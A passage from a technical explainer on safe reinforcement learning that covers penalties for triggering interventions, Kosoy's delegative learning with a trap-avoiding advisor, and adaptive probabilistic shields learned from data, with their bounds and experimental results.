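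$$R\,P(\pi)\ \le\ V^\pi-\tilde V^\pi\ \le\ \Big(R+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P(\pi).$$

An intervention loses at least $R$, and also loses the rewards that would have followed, which are worth at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Any positive $R$ makes every optimal policy of the absorbing MDP avoid interventions. Triggering an intervention gives a negative reward and nothing afterwards. The agent can always take a permitted action instead, and no other reward is negative. Penalising the accident itself requires a much larger penalty, above 990 on the road with $q=0.001$. If the long road is the backup and $\eta=0$, every attempt to take the shortcut triggers an intervention, so even a small penalty works.

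In practice, the learner finds only an approximate solution. If its value in the absorbing MDP is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, its reward in the original problem is at most

$$\Big(R+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P(\pi^*)+\varepsilon$$

below that of any policy $\pi^*$ chosen for comparison. Without interventions, its discounted probability of failure is at most $\varepsilon/R$ above what it was with them.

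With $\gamma=0.99$, the total reward can be as high as 100. A learner within $\varepsilon=0.5$ of the optimum has therefore done very well, but with $R=1$ the safety bound allows its failure probability to rise by 0.5. Setting $R=100$ reduces the allowed rise to 0.005 for the same $\varepsilon$, although it increases the multiplier on $P(\pi^*)$ from 101 to 200.

The reward bound is useful only if the best safe policy rarely triggers an intervention. If the backup takes over too readily, the learner can't explore past that point. Wagener and colleagues show that, among the safest intervention rules, the one based on the lowest achievable risk leaves the most room to explore. But computing that risk requires much of the knowledge the learner lacks. In their simulated robot tasks, the method had far fewer violations during training than standard constrained learning methods.

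### Learning from an advisor who avoids traps

Some environments cannot be learned safely without outside help. Suppose a driver must choose once between two roads that look identical, one leading to a permanent reward and the other to a pit with no way out. Any policy has at least a 50% chance of entering the pit in at least one of the two possible arrangements of the roads.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) describes an agent that can let an advisor choose an action. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the long-run average reward still achievable, so it never enters a trap. It must also take a nearly optimal action with at least a fixed probability. The agent knows a finite list of possible environments and how the advisor would behave in each.

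The agent samples one of the still-plausible environments according to their probabilities and acts for a while as if it were the true one. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action in every plausible environment. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor, whose choice helps rule out some environments. The number of delegations is therefore limited, except in unlikely cases.

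If total reward is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent's regret is at most a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. The regret therefore approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient, even though it has only one run and can't undo its mistakes. But convergence is slow, since a bound ten times smaller requires a time horizon ten thousand times longer.

Kosoy also allows for "corrupt" states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable. The proof merges them into one absorbing state with no reward. Merging them doesn't change the leading terms of the value as $\gamma$ approaches 1, provided that every uncorrupted state has a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption. This is an approximate version of the result that a loose ban doesn't reduce the optimal value.

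The advisor has to know where the traps are, so the method only transfers the advisor's safety knowledge. Kosoy calls the assumptions unrealistic for human advisors and says they make the model unsuitable for preventing catastrophes that the advisor couldn't already avoid.

### Shields from learned models

A learner can also build its own shield as it gathers data. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the learner is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. This would be enough to build an exact shield for an outright ban before training starts, because the deletion algorithm doesn't use probabilities. Their shield permits some risk, so the learner has to estimate the probabilities.

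The learner counts the transitions it observes and calculates a range for each transition's probability. By default, it updates the shield every 1,000 episodes, using the worst case within these ranges. The shield permits an action if the agent can then keep the risk of failure over the next 100 steps to 5% or less. If no action qualifies, the shield permits actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. It doesn't track risks already taken, so it doesn't guarantee a 5% limit for the whole run.

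Uncertainty makes untried actions look dangerous, and a shield that blocks them also prevents the learner from discovering that they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose at random from all actions. Training isn't fully protected as a result, because a 100-step episode has a more than 99% chance of including at least one such step.

They tested the method on five small simulated tasks with between 202 and 2,000 states, repeating each experiment 100 times. The default shield gave these results after training:

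| Task | Average reward | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding another aircraft | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Passing a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Avoiding sinkholes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Choosing between two long roads | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Flying near a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the agent earned 9.57 on the two-road task but failed 40.1% of the time. Near the gravity well, it earned 30.35 and failed 99.2% of the time, even though training penalized failure. With a shield built from the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 there, with a 4.5% risk. With the learned shield, it was about as safe but earned less than half as much, well short of what a designer with a complete model could achieve.

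In the aircraft task, the learned shield's failure rate was above 5%. The agent had found a fairly risky route early, and its estimates for that route became precise while its estimates for other routes stayed uncertain. The worst-case calculation then made the familiar route look safer, so the shield kept the agent on it even though a safer route might have existed.

The shield's lookahead also affected the results. In the two-road task, a 75-step lookahead let the agent take the dangerous road, and the agent failed as often as without a shield. A 100-step lookahead reduced the failure rate to zero. In the gravity task, extending the lookahead from 100 to 200 steps lowered the risk from 4.0% to 1.5% but also cut the reward from 8.27 to 1.24.
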